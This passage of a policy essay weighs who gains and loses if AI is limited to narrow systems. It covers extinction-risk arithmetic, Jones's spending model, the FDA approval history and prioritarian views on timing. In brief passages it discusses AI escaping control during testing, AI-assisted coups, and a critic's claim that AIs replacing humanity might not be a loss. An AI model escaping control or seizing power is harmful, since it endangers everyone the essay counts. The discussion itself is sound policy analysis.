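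People who might lose wages to general AI could also save money on the services it makes cheaper. An office worker who earns $40,000 a year might spend $5,000 of it on tax advice, translation and tutoring for her children. If general AI halved those prices, she would save $2,500 a year. That saving would outweigh the risk to her job if her chance of losing a year's pay were below 6.25 per cent, leaving aside unemployment benefits and the time it may take her to find new work. A retired neighbour who buys the same services would save the same amount and has no wage to lose.

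The neighbour may also have more to lose as an investor. Share prices reflect expected profits, so a ban could hurt AI companies' shareholders long before it affected anyone's job. Suppose she has a $200,000 pension fund, with a tenth of it in companies that depend on general AI. If a ban halved the value of those shares, she would lose $10,000, while a young worker with $5,000 invested in the same way would lose $250.

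The young worker has a different reason to worry, because in Restrepo's model most income eventually goes to whoever owns the computers. Someone with a large pension fund would receive part of that income, but someone who had just started saving would depend almost entirely on wages. Limiting AI to narrow systems would protect the young worker's main source of income, if it did keep wages up.

Workers whose output AI raises have the most immediate reason to oppose version (c), and in poor countries they far outnumber those it could replace. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. AI could make 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, and 18.7 per cent in high-income ones, according to World Bank figures reported by MyJoyOnline,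 a Ghanaian news site. For each job at risk, about 3.6 could benefit in developing countries, compared with 1.3 in rich ones. Withdrawing general assistants would therefore give up more potential gains for each job it protected in a poor country than in a rich one.

However, the losses may come first. Dawn reports that a study by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, found that workers in jobs AI could automate are often already online, while those whose work it could improve often lack a reliable connection. A clerk in a city office could lose her job to an AI assistant years before a village teacher can use one, so version (c) might help the clerk long before it deprived the teacher of anything.

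## Who gains when the risk of catastrophe falls?

Everyone alive would gain if a narrow-only policy lowered the risk of human extinction from AI, though the policy would take very different things from a clerk, a village teacher and the founder of an AI company. With about 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point (r = 0.01) prevents about 82 million deaths in expectation, which is more than the number of people who die from all causes in a year. The catastrophe would either kill everyone or not happen, so nobody could identify which people the policy had saved.

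About 22 million of those expected deaths would be among the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Hardly any of them own shares in AI companies or have a say in what the companies build, but they face the same risk of extinction as the people who do.

### Eight months for a child, a month for an old woman

Lowering the risk of catastrophe raises everyone's chance of survival by the same amount, but younger people gain more expected years of life. Suppose a 10-year-old boy has 70 years left to live and an 80-year-old woman has nine. If the danger is immediate, cutting the risk by one percentage point adds an expected 0.7 years (about eight months) to his life and 0.09 years (about 33 days) to hers.

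The gap widens if the danger is further off. In ten years' time the boy will almost certainly be alive, with 60 years left, so the reduction is worth about seven months to him. The woman has perhaps a 40 per cent chance of reaching 90, and would then have about four years left, so she gains about six days.

These gains have to outweigh what each person loses by waiting. The invented seventy-year-old patient lost two expected years under the policy. If she has ten years left without treatment, each point of r is worth about five weeks to her, so the policy would have to cut the risk by 20 points for her to break even. A child with 70 years left who also lost two years would break even at about three points.

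### What people would pay for a safer decade

Economists put a price on safety by looking at what people will give up to reduce small risks. If 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 in pay to lower their chance of a fatal accident by 1 in 10,000, together they would give up $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and American regulators use about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

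In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones applies that figure to AI. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000 per American. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the $100,000 pays for protecting all of a person's remaining years, so she could reasonably spread the payments over a long period, such as $5,000 a year for 20 years.

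People should pay that much only if the money removes the danger, and it might not. Jones therefore models the risk that remains after spending x as

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. In his main case, a 1 per cent risk of extinction arrives in ten years and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, lowering the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75.

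Even with such poor returns, the best choice in the model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to more than a year and a half of output, and it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 per cent, the best amount falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP a year.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he could not give an exact number, but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion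 a year.

He uses Covid-19 to check these large figures. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people, although he admits nobody knows whether that was the right amount.

None of this depends on concern for later generations, because the model counts only the value of a person's own remaining years. In Jones's main case, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent if people are selfish, and it rises to 29.5 per cent when he adds one future generation the size of today's population.

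However, Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A narrow-only policy would instead burden people with slower growth and later cures. In slides from August 2025, Jones lists a focus on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research, as a possible way to reduce the risk, but he adds a question mark and does not estimate the cost.

For a rough estimate of the lost growth, suppose the policy cost Americans all 2.4 points of yearly growth that AI adds in the World Bank's most optimistic scenario. If that lasted ten years and incomes then caught up at once, the average American would lose about $130,000 of output. At $100,000 per point, the policy would be worth that cost if r were above 1.3 points.

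That sum leaves out people who would die waiting for a cure, and Jones's earlier paper found that longer lives can justify much larger risks than greater wealth can. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than is rational for humanity as a whole. Self-interest is therefore a good reason to spend money on safety, but it is a reason to wait only for people who are likely to survive the wait.

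Counting in dollars also understates how much the poor gain. Ten million dollars is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If the same ratio held for a farmer who consumes $1,000 a year, one point of r would be worth $1,800 to her. Adding up the dollars would count an American's protection as 55 times as valuable as hers, although the policy lowers both people's risk of death by the same amount.

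### A test that governments already use

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue from the interests of living people, but they cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they calculate that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

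They then propose a package of vaccines, disease monitoring, nuclear agreements and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they expect it to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

- A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people gives each person at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
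- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Because the benefit might come only after ten years, they discount it by 7 per cent a year, the highest rate American regulators use. That leaves $646 billion.
- About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

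The weak point is the estimate that risk would fall by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we now know, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but nobody can measure it.

Their argument also supports some kinds of prevention much better than others. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, nearly $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI. They do not test a ban or a freeze, and they warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of cures. They count this among the burdens voters would not accept for the sake of the distant future. A narrow-only policy could still pass their test, but its supporters would have to show that r is large enough to justify delaying cures.

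### People who might never be born

Extinction would also prevent every later birth, and on the impersonal view that loss can matter more than the deaths. Suppose 10 billion people would be born in each of the next ten centuries. One percentage point of r would then protect a billion future lives in expectation, about twelve times the 82 million among people alive now.

The estimated gain is much larger if humanity has a longer future. Haggstrom quotes an earlier claim by Bostrom that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That requires at least 10^16 future lives, more than a million times the present population.

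By this count a delay does little harm, because a cure that arrives 20 years late will still be available to someone born in 2500. A permanent ban would do much more, since every later generation would go without whatever only general AI could provide.

On a person-affecting view, people who have not been conceived may have no claim to be born. When a couple decides not to have children, no child is worse off, because none exists. Likewise, extinction would not harm people who would never be conceived, although it would take a great deal from people already alive, including any hope of children.

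Even if humanity survives, a large policy also affects who is born, which creates what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Each person grows from one egg and one sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large policy changes which jobs people take, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century, hardly anyone alive would have existed without the policy.

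A woman born in 2090 under a narrow-only policy might die at 60 of a disease that general AI would have cured decades earlier. Without the policy, though, her parents would probably never have met, and she would not have existed. If her life is worth living, the policy did not make her worse off. It did not benefit her by making the world safer either, since without it she would not have been alive to face the danger. On a strict person-affecting view, therefore, neither the costs nor the benefits for distant generations count.

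Parfit imagined a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. If she waited several years, she would have a different child and could give it a better start. Having the baby now isn't worse for that baby, provided its life is worth living, because it would otherwise never exist. Yet she still seems to have a good reason to wait. Parfit concluded that one outcome can be worse than another even if it is worse for nobody in particular.

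That does not settle whether extinction is bad for this reason. The girl will have one child whether or not she waits, whereas extinction means no people instead of many. Someone can agree she should wait without thinking an empty planet would be a loss. Anyone who thinks adding happy people always makes the world better may have to accept that couples have a moral reason to keep having children.

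Longtermists, who regard improving the distant future as a key moral priority, often give great weight to these unborn people. Shulman and Thornley think governments cannot do the same, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. They would count future people only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster.

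How much citizens care seems to depend on how the question is asked. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that life in the future would be much better than it is today.

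The policy helps future people only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe, however many of them there may be. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the main arguments for AI risk turn out to be weak, work on poverty, global health and climate change becomes relatively more attractive.

### Does the case for delay need future people?

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, disagree about who gains when the risk of catastrophe falls. One critic of delay supposes that AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. The risk would fall by one percentage point, but about 680 million people, or 8.3 per cent of humanity, would die during the pause. The critic argues that if AI could have saved them, living people lose by waiting.

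The critic also doubts that counting future people justifies delay. An asteroid could end all complex life, but AIs that killed or replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. If their experiences and preferences mattered as much as ours, that civilisation would have moral value too. The critic therefore suspects that many supporters of delay are motivated by attachment to the human species, although they claim to care about everyone's well-being impartially.

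Opponents reply that nobody knows whether AIs would have experiences that matter, so treating their civilisation as equal to ours is a large assumption. They add that parents pass on many of their values through genes and upbringing, and that people have no such tie to AIs. The critic answers that AIs trained on human writing might inherit some of those values, and that uncertainty gives no reason to assume their world would be worse. But it also gives no reason to assume their world would be as good. The critic agrees that killing everyone alive would be a terrible thing to do to them.

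The dispute over whether delay benefits people alive today is about how fast it lowers the risk. One opponent concedes that, if future lives count for nothing, delay does more harm than good when each year of it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point. But this opponent expects the risk to fall faster than that, so that the argument for delay does not depend on counting future lives.

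Even on the critic's figures, the result depends on how many extra years of life AI would bring. The one-point reduction in risk saves 82 million people in expectation. If each has 40 years left, that is about 3.3 billion years of life, or nearly five years for each of the 680 million people who would die during the delay. Delay therefore loses more years than it saves only if faster AI would have given those people more than about five extra years each. A cure for ageing would easily do that, but modestly better cancer treatment would not.

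People can also think extinction is especially bad without adding up future lives, for example because they feel they owe it to earlier generations to pass on what they inherited. Bostrom himself thinks counting only existing people may be just one part of a more plausible view.

### Catastrophes that some people survive

An engineered pandemic, an attack on power grids or a seizure of power might leave most people alive, but some people would be more likely to die than others. Reducing the risk of such an event raises a person's chance of survival by the fall in the event's probability multiplied by her chance of dying if it happens. Suppose a virus would kill 2 per cent of people in countries with enough hospital beds and oxygen, and 10 per cent in countries without them. Lowering the chance of the pandemic by one percentage point would save, on average, 2 people in every 10,000 in the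 well-equipped countries and 10 in every 10,000 in the others.

Past pandemics have been at least that unequal. The 1918 influenza killed about 675,000 Americans, or roughly 0.65 per cent of the population. In India, then under British rule, it killed well over 10 million out of some 300 million people, or more than 3 per cent. It also killed unusually many young adults, whereas Covid-19 mainly killed the old.

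Covid also showed that money does not guarantee protection. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people but had nearly a fifth of the recorded deaths, 1.3 million out of more than 7 million, according to the figures Jones uses. This is partly because the American population is older than most and many poor countries did not record a large share of their deaths. Wealth mattered more once vaccines existed. By the end of 2021 most people in rich countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

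Experts have long considered a pandemic with survivors more likely than one that kills everyone. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. The median participant gave a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2 per cent chance that one would cause extinction.

People in poor countries could gain the most from preventing engineered pandemics, but limiting AI to narrow systems might not stop attackers who used specialist AI tools. Vaccines and disease monitoring would protect people whichever kind of AI the attackers used.

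Attacks on infrastructure would distribute the harm differently. If the power failed for weeks, patients on dialysis would be among the first to die. Hospitals with generators and fuel could keep some of them alive, and families with savings could move elsewhere. But the poorest would not always suffer most. A farmer who grows her own food and has no electricity might hardly notice the blackout at first, while a family on the twentieth floor in São Paulo would lose its water when the pumps stopped. The farmer would be in more trouble later if fertiliser and medicines no longer arrived.

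*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, describes the danger that AI will concentrate power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful systems. After a seizure of power, the new rulers' allies might prosper. Political opponents, unpopular minorities and migrants without citizenship would be in the most danger, because they depend most on courts and elections to restrain the government.

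General AI could also weaken the restraint on rulers that comes from needing soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to obey, because it might do much of their work. A narrow-only policy would help preserve that restraint if governments followed it too. Bostrom warns that a pause exempting national security could move AI into the military, which would reduce public oversight and might raise the risk of an AI-assisted coup. He also fears that enforcing a pause could require a powerful system of control and push societies towards totalitarianism. In either case, the people with the least political standing could end up in more danger.

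## Do patients waiting for a cure have a stronger claim than people protected from a risk?

A woman with motor neurone disease can tell a parliamentary committee how slower medical research would affect her. Nobody can testify that a narrow-only policy saved their life, because if the policy works, the catastrophe never happens. Politicians may therefore give the patient more weight than the number of lives at stake justifies. But she may also have a stronger moral claim than people who each face only a small risk, and if so, politicians would be right to give her more weight.

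### Identified and statistical lives

The American economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, he wrote, strangers will swamp the post office with small change. But if people hear that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will get worse and slightly more patients will die, few will shed a tear or write a cheque. The girl is an identified victim, while the extra hospital deaths are statistical because nobody can name in advance who will die.

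Schelling's essay also introduced the value of a statistical life, the measure that Jones applied to AI. Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, argues that Schelling hoped to avoid the moral difficulty of pricing a life by pricing risks instead, but made it worse. The method does not work for the girl. Her parents might pay everything they own for the operation, so economists cannot infer the strength of her claim from what people pay to avoid small risks.

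### Do people really care more about one victim?

In 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas, and her family received more than $700,000 in donations. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (1997), Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible reasons for such generosity. People may care more because they know vivid details about the victim, because she will certainly die without help, because rescuers can save a large share of those in danger, or because the accident has already happened.

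Only the share of victims saved made a consistent difference to people's support. Of 86 people who rated a series of safety measures, 51 per cent rated saving all 25 people who die each year at one road interchange above saving 25 of the 50,000 who die on roads across the country, while 15 per cent did the reverse. When another group saw the two schemes side by side, 51 per cent again preferred the interchange, so people seem to hold this view even when they can see that both schemes save the same number of lives. Describing the victim in more detail did not significantly raise support for a rescue.

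The share saved is a poor guide to policy because it depends on how someone describes the group. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that it makes little sense to treat a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population differently from one that kills a tenth of everyone. Campaigners on both sides of the AI debate could exploit this. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, but a policy that lowers the risk by two percentage points saves only 2 per cent of them in expectation. A patients' group could likewise speak of saving everyone with a particular disease or a tiny fraction of the people who die each year.

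Other experiments measured real gifts. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) found that people gave more to a victim who had already been chosen at random than to one who was about to be, although they knew nothing about either. People also gave more when a housing charity asked for money for a family it had already selected than for one it would select later.

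Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a university $5 each to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Those who saw a picture and a short description of a hungry girl gave $2.83 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Among participants who had first read a short lesson about people's tendency to favour individual victims, the average gift for the girl fell to $1.36, while the average gift in response to the statistics barely changed, at $1.26. In another experiment, adding the statistics to the girl's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43.

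If politicians reacted the same way, warning them about this bias would make them care less about patients without making them care more about a catastrophe.

Later research casts doubt on whether the bias exists. In 2016, researchers pooled 41 comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which accounts for a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in help. For a single victim the correlation was 0.10, and identifying the members of a group didn't increase help. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study with the hungry girl, in which Maier and colleagues found no sign of the effect. They also corrected the pooled results for the likelihood that unsuccessful studies go unpublished, which reduced the average correlation to 0.002.

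*New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports on a Dutch review, not yet peer reviewed, that also includes the effect among the findings that failed to replicate.

Experiments give little support to the claim that a policy of allowing only narrow AI is bound to fail because people can't help favouring identifiable people. But a gift of a few dollars to a stranger may be a poor guide to how a legislature treats patients who organise, vote and give evidence.

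### One large risk or many small ones

If people do favour identified victims, they may be right to do so. Jenni and Loewenstein cite philosophers on both sides. Douglas MacLean thought that heroic rescues make no economic sense when the same effort could reduce more risk elsewhere, while Allan Gibbard thought it immoral to leave an identified person to die when we could save her.

Suppose a mine collapses and traps one man, who will certainly die unless the company spends its whole safety budget on digging him out. The same money would protect 1,000 other miners who each face a 0.5 per cent chance of death, saving five lives on average. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible would protect the 1,000.

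The philosopher Johann Frick defends a theory that favours the trapped man. In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), he starts from the contractualist idea that a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them together. On Frick's version, ex ante contractualism, the strength of a person's objection is the harm she might suffer multiplied by her chance of suffering it, judged when the decision is made. If the decision goes against them, the trapped man is certain to die and each of the other miners has a 0.5 per cent chance of dying, so his objection is 200 times as strong as any of theirs.

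Frick supports this way of judging with an example. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Many parents would choose the second for their own child, and Frick thinks a government may choose it for all of them, although about 1,000 children will die. An ex post theorist, who judges a policy by how people actually end up, has trouble agreeing, because a dead child has a far stronger complaint than a child with a limp.

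The theory's awkward result in the mine gets worse as the numbers grow. If the money could protect a million miners from the same risk, it would save 5,000 lives, yet the trapped man's objection would still be the strongest. Frick accepts that contractualism is only one source of moral reasons, and that a large enough difference in total welfare can outweigh those reasons.

Ex post theorists have a more basic objection. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argue that when we know what we would decide with full information, we should make that decision now. Suppose a sealed envelope contains the names of the five miners who will die if the company rescues the trapped man. If the managers opened it, they would see five people facing certain death against one, and most contractualists agree that five equal claims outweigh one. The managers know this before they open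 it, whatever the names are, so it seems odd that leaving it shut should make it right to let the five die.

Someone who shares Frick's view could answer that people have to justify their choices with the information they have. Each of the 1,000 miners could accept a 0.5 per cent risk to save a colleague, just as people accept small risks when they drive.

Often nobody could name the people a precaution will save. If a government lowers a speed limit, journey times change and different cars meet at each junction. Fewer people die, but there may be no fact about who would have died under the old limit. Caspar Hare calls such people "merely statistical", and in "Obligations to Merely Statistical People" (2012) he argues that our duty to protect them is no weaker for that reason. This is persuasive, because a family whose daughter dies on the road has lost just as much whether or not anybody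 can say which speed limit would have saved her.

Norman Daniels, a philosopher of health care, thinks reasonable people can disagree about whether patients waiting for a cure have a stronger claim than people protected from a risk. He imagines five tablets that would save one woman who is certain to die without all of them. The tablets could instead protect five other women, each of whom needs one and has a 20 per cent chance of dying without it. Either choice saves one life on average. Some people think the woman in greatest danger should have the tablets, while others see no reason to prefer her. Daniels would leave such choices to a fair public process in which officials give their reasons, people can appeal and decisions can be revised.

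### The patient and the healthy adult

Suppose a policy limiting AI to narrow systems lowers a patient's chance of receiving a cure by five percentage points, and the cure would give her 20 more years. She loses one expected year (0.05 × 20). The same policy lowers the chance that a healthy adult with 50 years ahead of him dies in an AI catastrophe by two percentage points, so he gains one expected year (0.02 × 50).

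The patient differs from the trapped miner because she is only a statistical victim of the policy, even though she is an identified patient. Her doctors know that she is ill, but they don't know that general AI would save her. In 95 cases out of 100 the policy makes no difference to her, because she would get the cure anyway or would never get it. If she dies, nobody will be able to tell whether the policy was to blame. There may be no fact of the matter, since general AI would have changed which experiments scientists ran and which patients joined the trials.

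A healthy adult facing a risk of human extinction is an unusual kind of statistical victim. Nobody can say beforehand who will die in a pandemic or a mining accident, but everyone knows that they would die in an extinction, even though nobody knows whether one will happen.

Ex ante contractualists give no extra weight to a name or a diagnosis, so on these figures the two claims are equal, and small changes can make either one stronger. The policy would also make the patient safer from a catastrophe. If she has five years left without the cure, that added safety is worth about five weeks to her and reduces her loss to 0.9 years. The healthy adult might one day need a similar cure. If the policy lowers his chance of ever receiving one by one percentage point, his gain falls to 0.8 years, and the patient has the stronger claim.

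With a million such patients and five billion such adults, the patients would lose 900,000 expected years in total and the adults would gain four billion. It is hard to believe that the five-week difference between one patient's loss and one adult's gain should outweigh that, and Frick's allowance for total welfare seems designed for such cases.

Other patients would have a much stronger complaint. In the earlier table, a five-year delay lowered the chance of receiving treatment by 14.5 percentage points for someone with a 10 per cent yearly risk of death. If the treatment would give her 20 more years, she would lose 2.9 expected years. A healthy adult with 50 years ahead would gain as much only if the policy cut the risk of catastrophe by nearly six points. For a child with 70 years ahead, a cut of about four points would be enough. Ex ante contractualists who believe the reduction would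 be only one point should therefore side with this patient, unless they think the number of people protected is large enough to override her claim.

Ex post theorists need to know how the patient's chance falls by five points. Suppose a million people have her disease. In one case, the policy only delays the cure, but 5 per cent of the patients die during the delay. Some 50,000 people then lose 20 years each, although nobody knows in advance who they will be. In another case, the policy has a 5 per cent chance of preventing the discovery altogether, so either all million patients lose the cure or none do. Each patient has the same prospects in both cases, but the policy is certain to have victims only in the first.

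Michael Otsuka has defended an ex post approach, which discounts a harm by the chance that anyone will suffer it instead of by each person's own chance. On that approach, a patient's complaint against the delay is worth nearly the full 20 years, because the delay is certain to kill 50,000 people. The catastrophe would have victims too, but the policy changes the chance that there will be any by only two percentage points, so the healthy adult's complaint is still worth one year.

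| Way of comparing claims | Patient | Healthy adult | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's expected years | 1 year for each of a million people | 1 year for each of five billion people | Healthy adults, by their numbers |
| Ex ante contractualism | 1 year | 1 year | Equal, before the smaller effects |
| Ex post, discounted by the chance of any victim, when some patients are sure to die waiting | Nearly 20 years | 1 year | Patient |
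| Ex post, discounted in the same way, when all patients lose the cure or none do | 1 year | 1 year | Equal |
| Ex post, with no discount | 20 years | 50 years | Healthy adult |

The last row is the least plausible, because without a discount for low probability we would have to ban every activity that could conceivably kill someone, including flying aeroplanes over houses. In the middle rows, the answer depends on facts nobody knows, such as whether the cure would have come anyway. The table also leaves out the view that a benefit matters more to someone who is already badly off, which could be a separate reason to favour the patient.

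The contractualist case for the policy becomes more complicated as people's prospects change. A 20-year freeze on general systems might improve a healthy forty-year-old's prospects when it begins, but she might fall ill in its tenth year. Frick considers a lottery that picks a few people for fatal medical experiments that benefit everyone else. The lottery might improve each person's prospects beforehand, but doctors would eventually have to kill a particular person, who could then object. When a policy involves later choices, he argues, officials must also be able to justify each choice to the people it affects at the time. Officials who renewed the freeze in its tenth year would therefore have to justify it to the woman as a patient, and could not rely only on her good prospects at the start.

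### What happened with medicines

American drug regulation is the closest tested parallel. Since 1962, companies have had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is effective as well as safe, which usually takes years of trials. Those trials protect future patients, whom nobody can identify in advance, but they make people who are ill now wait for drugs that might help them.

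AIDS patients turned this into a political fight. ACT UP, a protest group founded in New York in 1987, argued that people who would die within a year or two had little to fear from an unproven drug. In October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and later that month the agency announced faster procedures for life-threatening diseases. In 1992 it created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a change in blood tests, while it gathers proof that patients live longer or feel better. The FDA approved indinavir, one of the drugs that made HIV survivable, in 42 days in 1996. Around 50,000 Americans with AIDS had died the year before, so even a few months' delay would have led to many more deaths.

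Some activists later changed their minds about speeding up drug approval. In 1993, a trial of 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms found that those who took the drug AZT at once lived no longer than those who waited until they became ill. After three years, 92 per cent of the first group were alive, compared with 94 per cent of the second. The following year the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, urged the FDA to demand a larger trial before approving the next class of drugs. Other activists were furious. The activists who wanted more caution were as sick as those who wanted less, so being an identified patient did not by itself give someone a reason to prefer speed.

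Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student with head and neck cancer, wanted the experimental drug cetuximab but did not qualify for the trials. She died in 2001. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA and argued that dying patients have a constitutional right to drugs that have passed the first stage of human testing. Two of three appeal judges agreed in 2006, but the full court rejected the claim by eight votes to two in 2007 and left the matter to elected politicians.

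The FDA had meanwhile approved cetuximab for Abigail's type of cancer, but when doctors gave the drug by itself to patients whose cancer had returned and no longer responded to chemotherapy, tumours shrank in only about 13 per cent of them. So although Abigail was an identified patient, we still cannot say that the FDA's rules caused her death. In 2018 Congress passed a "right to try" law for people in her position. Few have used it, partly because companies do not have to supply the drug.

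Critics of the FDA say its worst mistakes are invisible. If it approves a dangerous drug, newspapers can print the victims' names, and officials may lose their jobs. If it takes too long to approve a good one, the people who die waiting appear to have died of their disease. Sam Kazman, a lawyer at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued in 1990 that this makes regulators too cautious. When an agency announces that a new drug will save 10,000 lives a year, he suggested asking how many people died during the years of review. If they are right, Schelling's distinction works against patients waiting for a drug, because those who die waiting are statistical victims, while those harmed by an approved drug can be named.

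Deaths caused by haste can be as hard to see as deaths caused by delay. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart patients encainide or flecainide, which the FDA had approved because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. A trial then compared the drugs with a placebo in patients who had survived a heart attack. Over about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Until then, each death had looked like an ordinary death from heart disease, and doctors discovered the harm only because the trial had a comparison group.

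Nobody could run such a trial for an AI catastrophe, because there is only one world and so no group to compare it with. A government could perhaps copy part of accelerated approval by letting medical researchers use a new general system under close supervision while outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour. That would help only if the danger came mainly from wide release. If a system could escape control while its developers were still building or testing it, the exception would create the risk that the policy was meant to prevent. A patient who asks for general AI is also asking other people to accept a risk, whereas Abigail Burroughs asked to risk only her own life.

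## Is it fair to make some people wait so that others are safer?

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. By that standard, a narrow-only policy can look unfair, because it makes patients with little time left wait so that healthier people can be safer. But a catastrophe would kill the patients too, and people disagree about who is worst off.

### The case for giving the worst off a faster launch

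Bostrom gives two reasons why prioritarians should want superintelligence sooner than people who just add up everyone's years. The worse off have less to lose from the gamble and more to gain, and the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. He therefore expects an early launch to benefit the old, the sick, the poor, the downtrodden and the miserable more than people who are comfortable now.

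The two people in the earlier example have 5 and 60 years left, and each would gain 20 years from a successful launch. At a risk of 50 per cent, launching adds 7.5 expected years to the first person's life and takes 20 from the second's. Someone who counts all years equally should refuse, because the two lose 12.5 expected years between them. A prioritarian who counts each of the first person's years three times should accept, because the first person's gain then counts as 22.5 years, which is more than the second person's loss of 20.

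The extra weight prioritarians give to the worse off is separate from the point that money does more for the poor. Bostrom imagines a rich man who has run out of cash and needs a taxi, so that $100 would help him as much as it would help a poor man. Prioritarians would still give it to the poor man, because his life is worse overall. Similarly, they might give an extra year of life to someone who will die young, even if a long-lived person would enjoy it just as much.

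### Who counts as badly off?

Whether an older person counts as better or worse off than a younger one depends on what one measures. Measured by remaining years, an 80-year-old woman with nine years left is worse off than a ten-year-old boy with 70, and giving her priority favours an earlier launch.

If we measure how badly off people are by the years they have already lived, the boy is worse off and the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects this measure. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim to it just from having lived fewer years.

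Bostrom thinks total lifespan is a better measure. It treats the two patients equally, because both would die at 30 without the dose. For the boy and the old woman, though, who is worse off depends on whether medicine improves. If it stood still, the boy would die at 80 and the woman at 89, making him worse off. But Bostrom expects medicine to keep improving. If life expectancy in rich countries keeps rising at its recent rate, he says, people now aged about 80 will have the shortest total lives, because the young will benefit from decades of progress. Giving priority to people with shorter lives would then favour an earlier launch. He leaves the question open for poor countries, where many children die in infancy.

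If specialist tools work well, they will add more years to the boy's life than to the woman's. Her claim to priority would then become stronger, but the boy and most other people would have less reason to hurry.

Bostrom's last measure, which he calls the "full cup", treats death before about 70 as a misfortune but gives little value to years beyond that. A life of 1,400 years would be worth little more than one of 70, unless it was happier. The old would therefore have little to lose in a catastrophe, while the young could lose years they need to reach 70. He accepts that this view would make the best launch date significantly later.

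But he thinks much of the view's appeal probably comes from the illness, pain and loneliness that old age now brings. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. A year later, the surviving patients would give up even less. This is good evidence against the view, because these people wanted more life even in poor health.

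### A fair innings

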